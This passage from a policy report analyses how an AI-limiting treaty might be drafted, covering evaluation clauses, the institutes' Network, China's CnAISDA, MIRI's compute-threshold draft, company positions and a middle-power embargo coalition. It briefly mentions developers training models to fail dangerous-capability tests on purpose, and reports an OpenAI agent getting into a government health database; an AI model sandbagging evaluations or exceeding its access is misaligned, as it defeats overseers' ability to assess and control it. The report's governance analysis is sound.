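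### Turning a practice into a clause

Suppose drafters want to use the provision on safeguards in a treaty against AI-assisted biological weapons. They might write:

> Before a developer in its territory releases a covered model, each Party shall ensure that an institute listed in Annex A tests the model on the questions in Annex B, with safeguards disabled. If the model answers more than 50% of the questions correctly, the Party shall prohibit the developer from releasing the model's weights.

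The weights are the files that let anyone run a copy of the model, and people who have them can often remove its safeguards. Only the words "with safeguards disabled" come from the guidance, and they settle a choice that the guidance leaves to the evaluator. The drafters had to add everything else:

- **Who tests.** A government's own institute might go easy on a national champion, while a foreign one might learn the company's secrets. The clause must also say whether testers see only the model's answers or its inner workings too.
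- **Which models.** The guidance can apply to any large language model. A treaty needs a definition of "covered model" and a rule on whether an update requires a new test.
- **What threshold.** The guidance contains none, and a number alone is not enough. If a model gets 52 of 100 questions right, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 62%. It would take about 10,000 questions to narrow that to between 51% and 53%, so the clause must say who gets the benefit of the doubt. It must also fix the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly has a 40% chance of getting it right at least once in ten independent tries.
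- **What follows a failure.** Here the answer is a ban on releasing the weights. The developer could still offer the model as an online service, and a separate clause would have to deal with that.

The treaty would also give developers a reason to want low scores. They normally want high ones, and the guidance warns that a model may do too well because it has seen the questions before. Under this clause, a developer could instead train the model to get exactly these questions wrong. Keeping the questions secret would help, and the Canadian institute recommends withholding sensitive test material on biological and other weapons, according to UK AISI. But many governments would then have to accept a limit based on questions they could not read.

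The ban on releasing weights is also not purely technical. Chinese companies make the best downloadable models, so the ban would affect them more than their leading American rivals, which mostly keep their weights private. If the Network proposed the ban, Beijing would notice that it came from a group that includes the United States but not China.

### Expertise without authority

The case for the Network as a drafter depends on its members having the expertise, sharing their methods and enjoying their governments' support.

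**Expertise** is the strongest part of the case, but it varies widely between institutes. Adan and colleagues checked what each institute did in the three joint testing exercises, using the published records. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the third. The records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran them. The records also don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

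Some of the relevant expertise is outside the Network. Since April 2024, the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The institutes would also need treaty lawyers.

The members share methods, at least for the simpler tests, but they may still disagree about what is too dangerous to release. Their guidance builds mainly on an American draft that NIST intends for voluntary use. This should make the text easier for Washington to accept.

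**Government support** is the Network's weakest point as a drafting body. CAISI takes part in the Network to advance practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST adds that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests". Most national institutes presumably advocate for their own countries too, and NIST deserves credit for being open about it. But a Chinese official would reasonably take "authoritarian influence" to mean China, and would not expect a neutral draft from the Network.

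CAISI doesn't have much power at home either. It can't stop a company from releasing a model, and its testing agreements with the leading developers are voluntary. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its test reports while the government put a new executive order into effect. CAISI would struggle to promise other countries regular test reports when its own government can stop them.

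Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where the people who know most about testing models often lack the power to make decisions. The EU's AI Office is an exception within the Network because it can enforce the law on general-purpose models. Even if the other institutes agreed on a good clause, they would still have to persuade their foreign, trade and defence ministries to accept it.

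### China's absence

China attended the Seoul summit but did not join the countries that promised to build a network of institutes. It was not a founding member of the network either, although some Chinese experts attended meetings in San Francisco. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists several possible reasons. China may have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have preferred like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

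In February 2025, eight Chinese universities and research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of the Paris summit and presented it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Its experts include Andrew Yao, who signed the Beijing red lines, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. It did not test models itself, but some of its member institutions did, for example by checking whether a model would advise users on making dangerous chemicals.

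Singer and colleagues think that CnAISDA's leaders credibly claim the government's support, but they could not establish its exact relationship with the state. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes CnAISDA at its launch as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. Admitting CnAISDA would therefore bring some very good Chinese scientists into the Network, but not necessarily anyone who could speak for the Chinese government.

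Its name also raises a translation problem. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina notes. An English clause on cooperation in AI safety could be read in Chinese as an agreement to cooperate on state security, which most of the Network's members would not want to sign. The drafters would have to state which risks they meant.

China could begin cooperating with the Network without joining it. The Network's first joint test used a downloadable model, so a Chinese laboratory could run the same questions on the same model and compare its scores with the Network's. Neither side would need to show the other an unreleased model. If the scores differed, the two teams would have found a flaw in the testing method before a treaty relied on it.

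### Writing the technical annexes

Like the UN Panel, the Network is much better suited to writing technical annexes than a whole treaty. Governments would set the limits, and the institutes would specify how many attempts each test should include, which records to keep and how to treat uncertain results. The EU already divides the work in a similar way. Its Code of Practice requires developers' tests to be valid and reproducible, and the Network's guidance cites that requirement and explains how evaluators can meet it.

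The Network's speed is a concern, because it took 20 months to produce its first guidance, which covers some of the easiest tests. A treaty on frontier AI would need annexes on agents and on resistance to misuse, where the methods are less settled. The institutes could start on these annexes now, since UK AISI says agents are the next topic.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This would matter even more for a treaty annex, because governments are unlikely to trust a test that only rival states' institutes can run.

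China would have to take part from the beginning, which the United States might not accept inside the Network. Treaty negotiators would probably find it easier to create a separate technical group and recruit people from both the Network's institutes and CnAISDA's members. The seismologists who prepared the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban worked in a group of this kind, with members from both sides of the Cold War.

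## Draft treaties from outside government, and the role of AI companies

A joint technical group would need a mandate from governments before it could write an annex. People outside government can draft a treaty without a mandate, though only states can adopt it. Several researchers, campaigners and company executives have published texts on limiting AI.

### How an outside draft reaches the table

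Outsiders normally can't submit text to a negotiation between governments, so a state has to submit it for them. The talks need a mandate wide enough to cover the text, and the other delegations must agree to work from it. They usually rewrite it heavily.

Two drafts from 1997 had different results. That year Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, and other Nobel Peace Prize winners launched a code of conduct for arms sales. Lawyers and campaigners turned the idea into a draft treaty, a few governments took it up, and in 2006 the UN General Assembly started the work that led to the Arms Trade Treaty. Also in 1997, lawyers, scientists and other experts wrote a model convention to abolish nuclear weapons, with detailed rules on inspection. Costa Rica circulated it at the UN that year, and again with Malaysia in 2007. When states negotiated a ban in 2017, without the nuclear powers,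 they wrote a much shorter text of their own.

A halt to frontier AI looks more like the nuclear model than the arms-trade proposal. The arms-trade proposal let exporters keep selling to most of their customers, while the nuclear model required the strongest states to give up their strongest weapons, and good drafting couldn't make up for that.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed outside draft comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. (Another outside draft would have middle powers act without either of them.)

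An Executive Council, initially with only those two members, would govern the coalition. It would act only by unanimous agreement, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that would track chips, training and research. The draft sets four main limits.

| Limit | Rule | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Training above this needs approval and monitoring | Hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models this size have seemed harmless |
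| 10²³ operations | Nobody may retrain an existing model with more than this | Nobody can recall models that are already public, but governments can prevent large changes to them |
| 10²⁴ operations | No training run may exceed this | It is slightly below what near-leading models used in mid-2025, which leaves a safety margin |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger groups of chips must be in declared, monitored sites | Few individuals own this many, at about $500,000, and smaller groups are harder to find |

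The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Running efficiently, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. An undeclared group of that size would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone cheating could therefore exceed the lower training limit, but exceeding the upper one would be impractical.

MIRI's proposed ban starts at a tenth of the training compute in the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With 10,000 H100s, the shared research facility that campaigners from the Global South want would reach MIRI's limit in about three days.

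The limits would also weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 would achieve what took nearly 5 × 10²⁴ in mid-2025, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used less than that larger amount. To stay equally strict, the chip limit would have to fall from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then be monitoring ordinary people's computers. To avoid this, the draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea.

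Unanimity makes it harder to keep the limits up to date. The head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the old limit returns after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve the change. The same limit allows more capable models each year.

Some of the wording needs a lawyer's attention, though the mistakes are easy to fix. Each party "does not develop" superintelligence under Article I but "shall report" training runs under Article IV, and it's unclear whether the first phrase creates the same kind of duty. The definitions cover groups of more than 16 chips, while a later article exempts groups of fewer than 16, so neither covers a group of exactly 16, such as two standard eight-chip servers.

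The draft handles proof better. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, expect states to split the draft's contents among several agreements, and say that the political will doesn't exist. They accept that the plan would give up the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse their powers to monitor researchers. They also warn that once AI can do much of the work of AI development, limiting training is not enough and governments must also control how companies run existing models. According to several leading companies, AI was at or near that point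 in 2026, so a sponsor would have to update the draft before using it.

#### Who would accept it?

A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, keeps the same numbers but has a very different council. It was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI authors. Its council has seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions need only a majority, so the United States and China could agree and still lose 13 to 2. The writers say they are "not well-versed in international law".

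The 15-seat version would have more legitimacy, but neither superpower is likely to accept being outvoted on decisions about its own companies. The two-member council avoids that problem but disadvantages every other country. For example, a French laboratory that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site.

Many governments would probably object most to Article XII. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it allows sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

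MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals would cooperate as they have against common enemies. Chinese Nationalists and Communists, for example, suspended a civil war to fight Japan. The paper concedes that readers could object that the threat from AI is neither clear nor external. This objection is serious because the Nationalists and Communists could both see the Japanese army, while American and Chinese leaders don't agree that AI threatens them in a comparable way.

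MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. It suggests they start with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up communication channels between officials and give advance notice of major training runs. The US-China incident channel resembles part of this second stage.

### Two campaign texts

The one-page Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, organised it, and more than 200 prominent people signed it, including some employees of leading AI companies. The call gives examples of possible prohibitions but leaves the choice to governments.

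A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the statement received more than 50,000 signatures. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". A treaty with these conditions would have to specify who decides whether scientists agree, how to measure public support, and in which countries to measure it.

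| | MIRI draft | Red lines call | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training, chips and research | Prohibitions for governments to choose | A ban with two conditions for lifting it |
| Authorship | Four researchers | Three research and campaign groups | One campaign group |
| Left to states | Final numbers and annexes | The red lines, tests and enforcement | Nearly everything |
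| Government response | No known sponsor | Some leaders want an institution that acts when AI crosses capability thresholds, but no talks have begun | No known sponsor for a treaty |

The shorter texts are better for showing that people want an agreement, and they are much easier to sign. But governments will almost certainly miss the deadline in the red lines call, and a negotiator who started from it now would still have to write every clause.

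### What the developers have said

Anthropic's position has changed considerably. After the Paris summit in February 2025, it wanted future summits to focus more on keeping democracies in the lead, alongside AI's risks and economic effects. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a global coalition of democracies whose members would share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. Less friendly countries could join if they met the coalition's standards.

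Speaking for those who want a halt, Amadori objected in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that the plan would not restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticizes the plan on different grounds, arguing that a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition should have power over the most dangerous systems, with the UN involved.

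By September Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three international agreements that he ranked by difficulty. The easiest is a narrow ban of the kind he proposed to the Security Council later that month. Testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest.

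The same essay urged Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. China's commerce ministry rejected it as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if China joined and others could verify it. So he wants an agreement with China, but Beijing would be very unlikely to accept a draft from him. He might be more useful in Washington, where officials who know his views on China might believe him if he said a limit Beijing wanted was safe to accept.

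OpenAI has made broader promises with less detail. Its *AI progress and recommendations* described slowing the whole field as a decision that safety research could inform. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", but it didn't say who should decide.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested an international research centre for advanced AI, modelled on CERN, and a monitoring agency like the IAEA. The company's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI, but did not ask any company to slow down yet, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200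 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

### The testing agreement that failed

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried checking each other without waiting for governments. In summer 2025 each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and both published results. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they discussed a legally binding arrangement in 2026. According to a Chinese summary by Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), each company would have tested models the other already sold, but not unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

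*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an investment article that relies on a podcast, reports that the two companies dropped the agreement at the contract stage for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two obstacles. A tester could use answers from a rival's model to train a cheaper copy of it, and a company that released a model after a rival's written warning could face much greater legal liability.

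A treaty could reduce both problems by having a government institute run the tests and making them compulsory for everyone. Still, it's discouraging that two American companies couldn't finish a contract about products any customer can already use.

### Should companies write their own limits?

The argument for letting companies draft is that they know things nobody else does. For example, MIRI's definition of a training run excludes methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. A developer knows how much more its model can do with better tools or more time to reason, and therefore how much improvement a limit on training would fail to prevent. Without that information, a drafter could write a strict limit that barely slowed developers down.

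But a company that gained from this gap would have a reason not to mention it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. Amodei may be sincere, but a slowdown could still protect Anthropic's lead.

The companies' knowledge is also not fully settled. OpenAI and Anthropic exchange data on their rates of progress but disagree on how to measure progress and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

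Anthropic's waiting period shows why a drafter shouldn't just copy what companies do now. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company that waits alone falls behind, so it's reasonable for the voluntary period to be shorter. But a treaty based on current practice would require a wait only about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Anthropic says it would accept if its rivals had to comply too.

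In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), some politicians called on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify. They said the framework should not replace government action, which they expected to be too slow.

Earlier treaties offer two models for dealing with an industry. Before states agreed the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies backed a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and some hosted trial inspections. Diplomats wrote the treaty, but the trials helped them work out how to inspect a plant without exposing its trade secrets. The 2003 tobacco convention, by contrast, requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests.

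As with chemicals, inspectors for an AI agreement would need access to private sites and help in understanding them. But a limit on frontier AI would restrict the developers' main product, as tobacco control does, whereas most chemical companies didn't sell nerve gas. These similarities seem a good reason to consult the companies closely but not let them write the limits.

### Safeguards

The first safeguard is **disclosure**. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). There is nothing wrong with that, but a government reading an appeal from employees would want to know that an employer had worked on it. In treaty talks, the secretariat could publish any wording a company proposes, along with the company's name and what it stands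 to gain.

Disclosure must also cover test results. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators, but both have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Their concern about trade secrets is fair. A treaty could let inspectors send their full findings to governments without the company's consent and keep commercial details out of the public version.

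**A consultative role** would let companies answer questions and comment on drafts without voting or choosing the final numbers. Drafters might learn the most by asking how a competitor could get around a clause, since engineers are likely to talk more openly about a rival's options than their own company's. Government testers could then check the answers.

Consulting through governments also reduces the legal risk to companies. Competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination need government support. American law generally protects companies that ask the government for a rule, even if they ask jointly.

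Chinese companies should take part in the same consultations. This is plausible, since the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024 and employees of other Chinese companies worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Their engineers would object to a ban on downloadable models, just as OpenAI's would object to a cap that removed the American advantage in computing power. If both groups can work with a definition, it probably doesn't give either country a hidden advantage.

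The agreement might still favour large companies, because established developers in both countries could agree on expensive tests that newcomers can't afford. The consultations would therefore also need to include smaller developers, as well as experts from countries with no frontier company to protect.

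## A coalition of middle powers without the United States and China

Middle powers (states with substantial economic or diplomatic influence that cannot match the United States or China in AI) could write and adopt a treaty limiting frontier AI before either superpower joins. They would then use the treaty to persuade or pressure the superpowers to join. Neither superpower could veto the wording, but the treaty would at first bind only countries that train very few frontier models.

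### A treaty or an industry

Most writing about middle powers and AI concerns a different kind of cooperation, aimed at depending less on American and Chinese technology. Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each kept control over how it used the results. The proposal would not limit what anyone may build. Public bodies would be the customers. Those in the EU spend roughly €2 trillion a year, and Brookings wants participating governments to commit a share of such spending and open their tenders to one another's suppliers.

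The two kinds of cooperation can conflict. Governments that had just paid for a joint training run would be less keen to cap training runs. They would also still need American chips. Brookings suggests building on Noetra, a Japanese project for AI in robots and factories, which plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The project could lose its hardware if a treaty angered Washington.

### Canada as the lead

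Canada seems the most natural convenor. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that middle powers must act together, because countries that are not at the table are on the menu. *The Future of Multilateralism* (Hague, 2026) quotes his plan for "building coalitions that work", issue by issue. Carney signed the September leaders' call. Three days before it was published, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened like-minded ministers to discuss AI safety.

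It's less clear that Canada wants a treaty without the superpowers. Carney has talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The United States and China both belong to that body, and its charter creates no legal obligations. If Carney has something similar in mind, he would need the superpowers from the start but not a treaty. *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Solomon raised the idea of an international organisation with his counterparts in the G7, which includes the United States.

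When reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic laws and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) interpreted his answer as suggesting that Canada was not leading them.

Canada's technical capacity is modest. Its AI safety institute began with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). That averages 10 million a year, roughly a tenth of the British institute's annual budget. Much of the Canadian money funds university research, and the government's own 13 projects covered subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of AI agents. The institute could help write a good clause on labelling AI-generated images, but would struggle with one on testing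 unreleased models.

A partnership with Britain covers part of that gap. The two governments renewed it on 13 October 2026, and Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists three areas of work:

- compatible security standards for AI
- more sharing of information, with sensitive reports going through Five Eyes channels
- regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them

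The two countries will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The wording on exchanges is more cautious than in 2024, when Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* committed them to measures for staff exchanges and shared computing. The agreement gives Canada access to the best government testers outside the United States, but it doesn't mention a treaty. The Five Eyes channels are also awkward for a coalition that is supposed to act without the United States, which is the alliance's largest member.

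Canada can raise AI governance with China's leaders. Carney met Xi Jinping on 17 November 2026, and the Canadian account of the meeting said they would strengthen cooperation on governing AI, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). The account named no body or timetable. The next day Carney called the lack of global governance "an enormous risk". Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) lists the economy, biological hazards, democracy and human dignity among his concerns. He proposed starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, which are much milder measures than threatening sanctions.

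The biggest doubt about Canada is its exposure to the United States, which buys roughly 70% of its exports. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Four days after Carney's Davos speech, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all Canadian goods if Canada made a trade deal with China. On AI, Solomon has since sounded firmer. When American officials and company chiefs urged other countries to minimise new rules, he answered that Canada would protect its people "on our own terms" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Solomon says Canada will stick with its own AI rules*). But when he took the job in 2025 he promised not to "over-index" on regulation and, according to the Canadian radio station CKOM, cited American and Chinese lack of interest in it. A government that considers Washington's views when setting its domestic rules would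 find it much harder to lead an embargo.

### How middle powers might stop superintelligence

The most developed text for such a coalition appeared in late 2025, and it does include an embargo. Its writers warn that middle powers may have to resort to a "Vassal's Wager", meaning that they would ally with a superpower and hope it respected their sovereignty once it had superintelligence. That bet would also rely on the superpower keeping control of the technology. The writers propose an agreement to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, in five parts:

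1. **Membership.** The agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then they don't have to confront anybody, so early signatories are not left facing Washington with a handful of allies.
2. **Limits at home.** Members accept checks that they are not developing superintelligence themselves. The writers suggest borrowing these from another text, such as the articles on training, chips and inspection in the MIRI draft.
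3. **Trade.** Members control exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement.
4. **Penalties.** The agreement lists red lines for AI research and ties a response to each. These rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. All members act at once, so that the target can't retaliate against just one.
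5. **Force.** In extreme cases members would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim the right to defend themselves.

The trade rule has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members may not trade certain chemicals with countries that stay out. The article on force has a much weaker legal basis, because the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Many likely members would also be claiming a right to attack the United States, which they rely on for their defence.

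The writers expect the coalition to grow because each new member makes staying out more expensive. If one superpower joined, the other would face its rival and the coalition together, and would probably give in. Getting the first superpower to join is the weak point, because it would have to halt its own work while its rival carried on. It would need to be confident that isolation would stop the rival in time. The writers accept that timing is critical. A government that thinks superintelligence is a few years away might accept huge economic losses for a chance of building it. One of the writers would be surprised if the coalition came together so fast that it never had to use its penalties.

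#### Who would make up the 20%?

The September leaders' call is the closest thing to a list of willing members. The President of Finland published it with signatures from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia, Kenya and others. Those countries have about 15% of the world's GDP but only 6% of its people.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed the call at launch | 15% | 6% |
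| The same, plus the rest of the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea | 34% | 12% |
| The same, plus India | 37% | 30% |

These are approximate figures for 2025. Rich middle powers can meet the GDP condition fairly easily but fall far short of the population condition. They would need India to join, or a group such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The proposal therefore depends on Global South governments that have shown little interest in a halt, and a drafter would have to offer them some access to AI, which is their top priority.

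The GDP condition, by contrast, may be too easy to meet. The United States alone has about 26% of the world's GDP, so a coalition with only 20% would be threatening to isolate an economy larger than its own.

### Picking members off

The obvious American response to such a coalition would be to deal with its members separately. Washington could offer one country chips, threaten another with tariffs and remind a third that it depends on the United States for its defence. Acting together protects members from retaliation only if they all stay, and each would have a reason to leave first.

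One of the proposal's writers conceded that this was a good point and that the first version had not addressed it. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but thought the coalition ultimately needs members that take the danger seriously. A government that expects even the best outcome of superintelligence to leave it under permanent American control would be hard to bribe.

The penalties seem the weaker half of this reply, because they would make governments more reluctant to join and would require members already under American pressure to punish one another. The point about conviction is better, and recent history supports both it and the objection. When Trump imposed tariffs in 2025, Britain, Japan, the EU and South Korea each made its own deal with him within a few months. But in January 2026, when he threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his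 claim to Greenland, they held together and he dropped the threat within days. The Europeans stayed united when they saw a danger to one country's territory. Few governments see AI as that kind of danger yet, although some are getting closer. On 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

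Gideon Rachman, a foreign-affairs columnist, is sceptical of the wider idea that middle powers can act together. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), written after the Shenzhen summit, he says that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. If he is right, a coalition will be harder to assemble each year as its members' hospitals and armies come to rely on American models. That is a strong reason not to expect much from such a coalition, and a reason for governments that want one to act soon.

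### What members could withhold

Middle powers do supply things that American AI companies can't easily replace. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement to halt superintelligence could work without every country if the coalition behind it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers have a large share of the chips and factories, but American companies dominate cloud computing. Britain's former technology secretary put five companies' share of the world's AI computing at 70%.

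| Supplier | What it controls | How soon a cut-off would hurt | Signed the September call at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | All the machines that print the most advanced chips | Years for new machines, sooner for repairs | Yes |
| Germany | The optics inside those machines | Years | Yes |
| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive chemicals and about half the silicon wafers | Months | No |
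| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | Months | No |
| Taiwan | Most of the advanced chips themselves | Weeks or months | No |

If these rough timings are right, the coalition has a problem, because the suppliers that could hurt American companies fastest have not even signed a call to "explore" an institution. Taiwan could do the most damage but is the least likely to try, since it depends on the United States for protection from China. It also couldn't easily sign a treaty, because most governments don't recognise it as a state.

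The Dutch chipmaking machines would give a coalition less leverage than they seem to. Existing machines would keep making chips for years if someone maintained them. The machines contain American parts, including a light source made in California, so the United States could stop the Dutch company ASML from building more. And because the Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, withholding them would slow the United States but not China. American officials would call that helping Beijing. To treat both countries evenly, a coalition would also have to stop selling and servicing the older machines that Chinese chipmakers use.

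Members would face severe losses. ASML's sales were about €33 billion in 2025. Chips made up nearly a quarter of South Korea's exports that year, and the country hosts 28,500 American troops to deter North Korea. According to Brookings, even if a group only wanted to build its own AI, Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security relationships to discourage members, or put tariffs on semiconductors. It would presumably do more to a group trying to close down America's leading industry.

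The Netherlands has already been the target of an export ban. On 30 September 2025 it took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers began to run short. The Dutch suspended their order about seven weeks later, once China had started to relax the ban. After a dispute over simple chips caused this much disruption, few Dutch ministers would willingly involve ASML in a dispute with both the United States and China.

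#### Pressure or access?

Brookings thinks middle powers should not use these supplies as leverage at all, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It would prefer both sides to recognise that they depend on each other.

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, are keener to use leverage, but for a different purpose. They describe four future scenarios, which differ in how fast AI advances and in the size of the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives.

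| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slower progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, one or a few companies pull ahead with systems that others can't copy, and the United States restricts who may use them. A country could then use its position in the supply chain to persuade Washington not to cut off its access. The Carnegie researchers find such leverage useful in almost every scenario, and most useful in those where AI threatens middle powers most.

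However, a country can't use the same leverage for two conflicting purposes. If South Korea uses its memory chips to secure access to the best American models, it can't also use them to stop American companies from building better ones. A halt would need pressure most in Chokepoint World, but each supplier would also be most tempted there to make a private deal. If the premium is small, withholding a few key supplies would achieve less, because many developers could build dangerous systems, some of them with Chinese models that anyone can download.

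### Could anyone check?

William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, wants middle powers to keep international cooperation going while the great powers neglect it, but he rejects binding limits on AI. In his speech of 30 April 2026, he said that inspectors can count warheads and measure uranium enrichment but could not tell whether a government was running a forbidden AI programme. A treaty that nobody can enforce would restrain only honest countries. Hague prefers shared norms, along with small groups of countries that control a particular capability.

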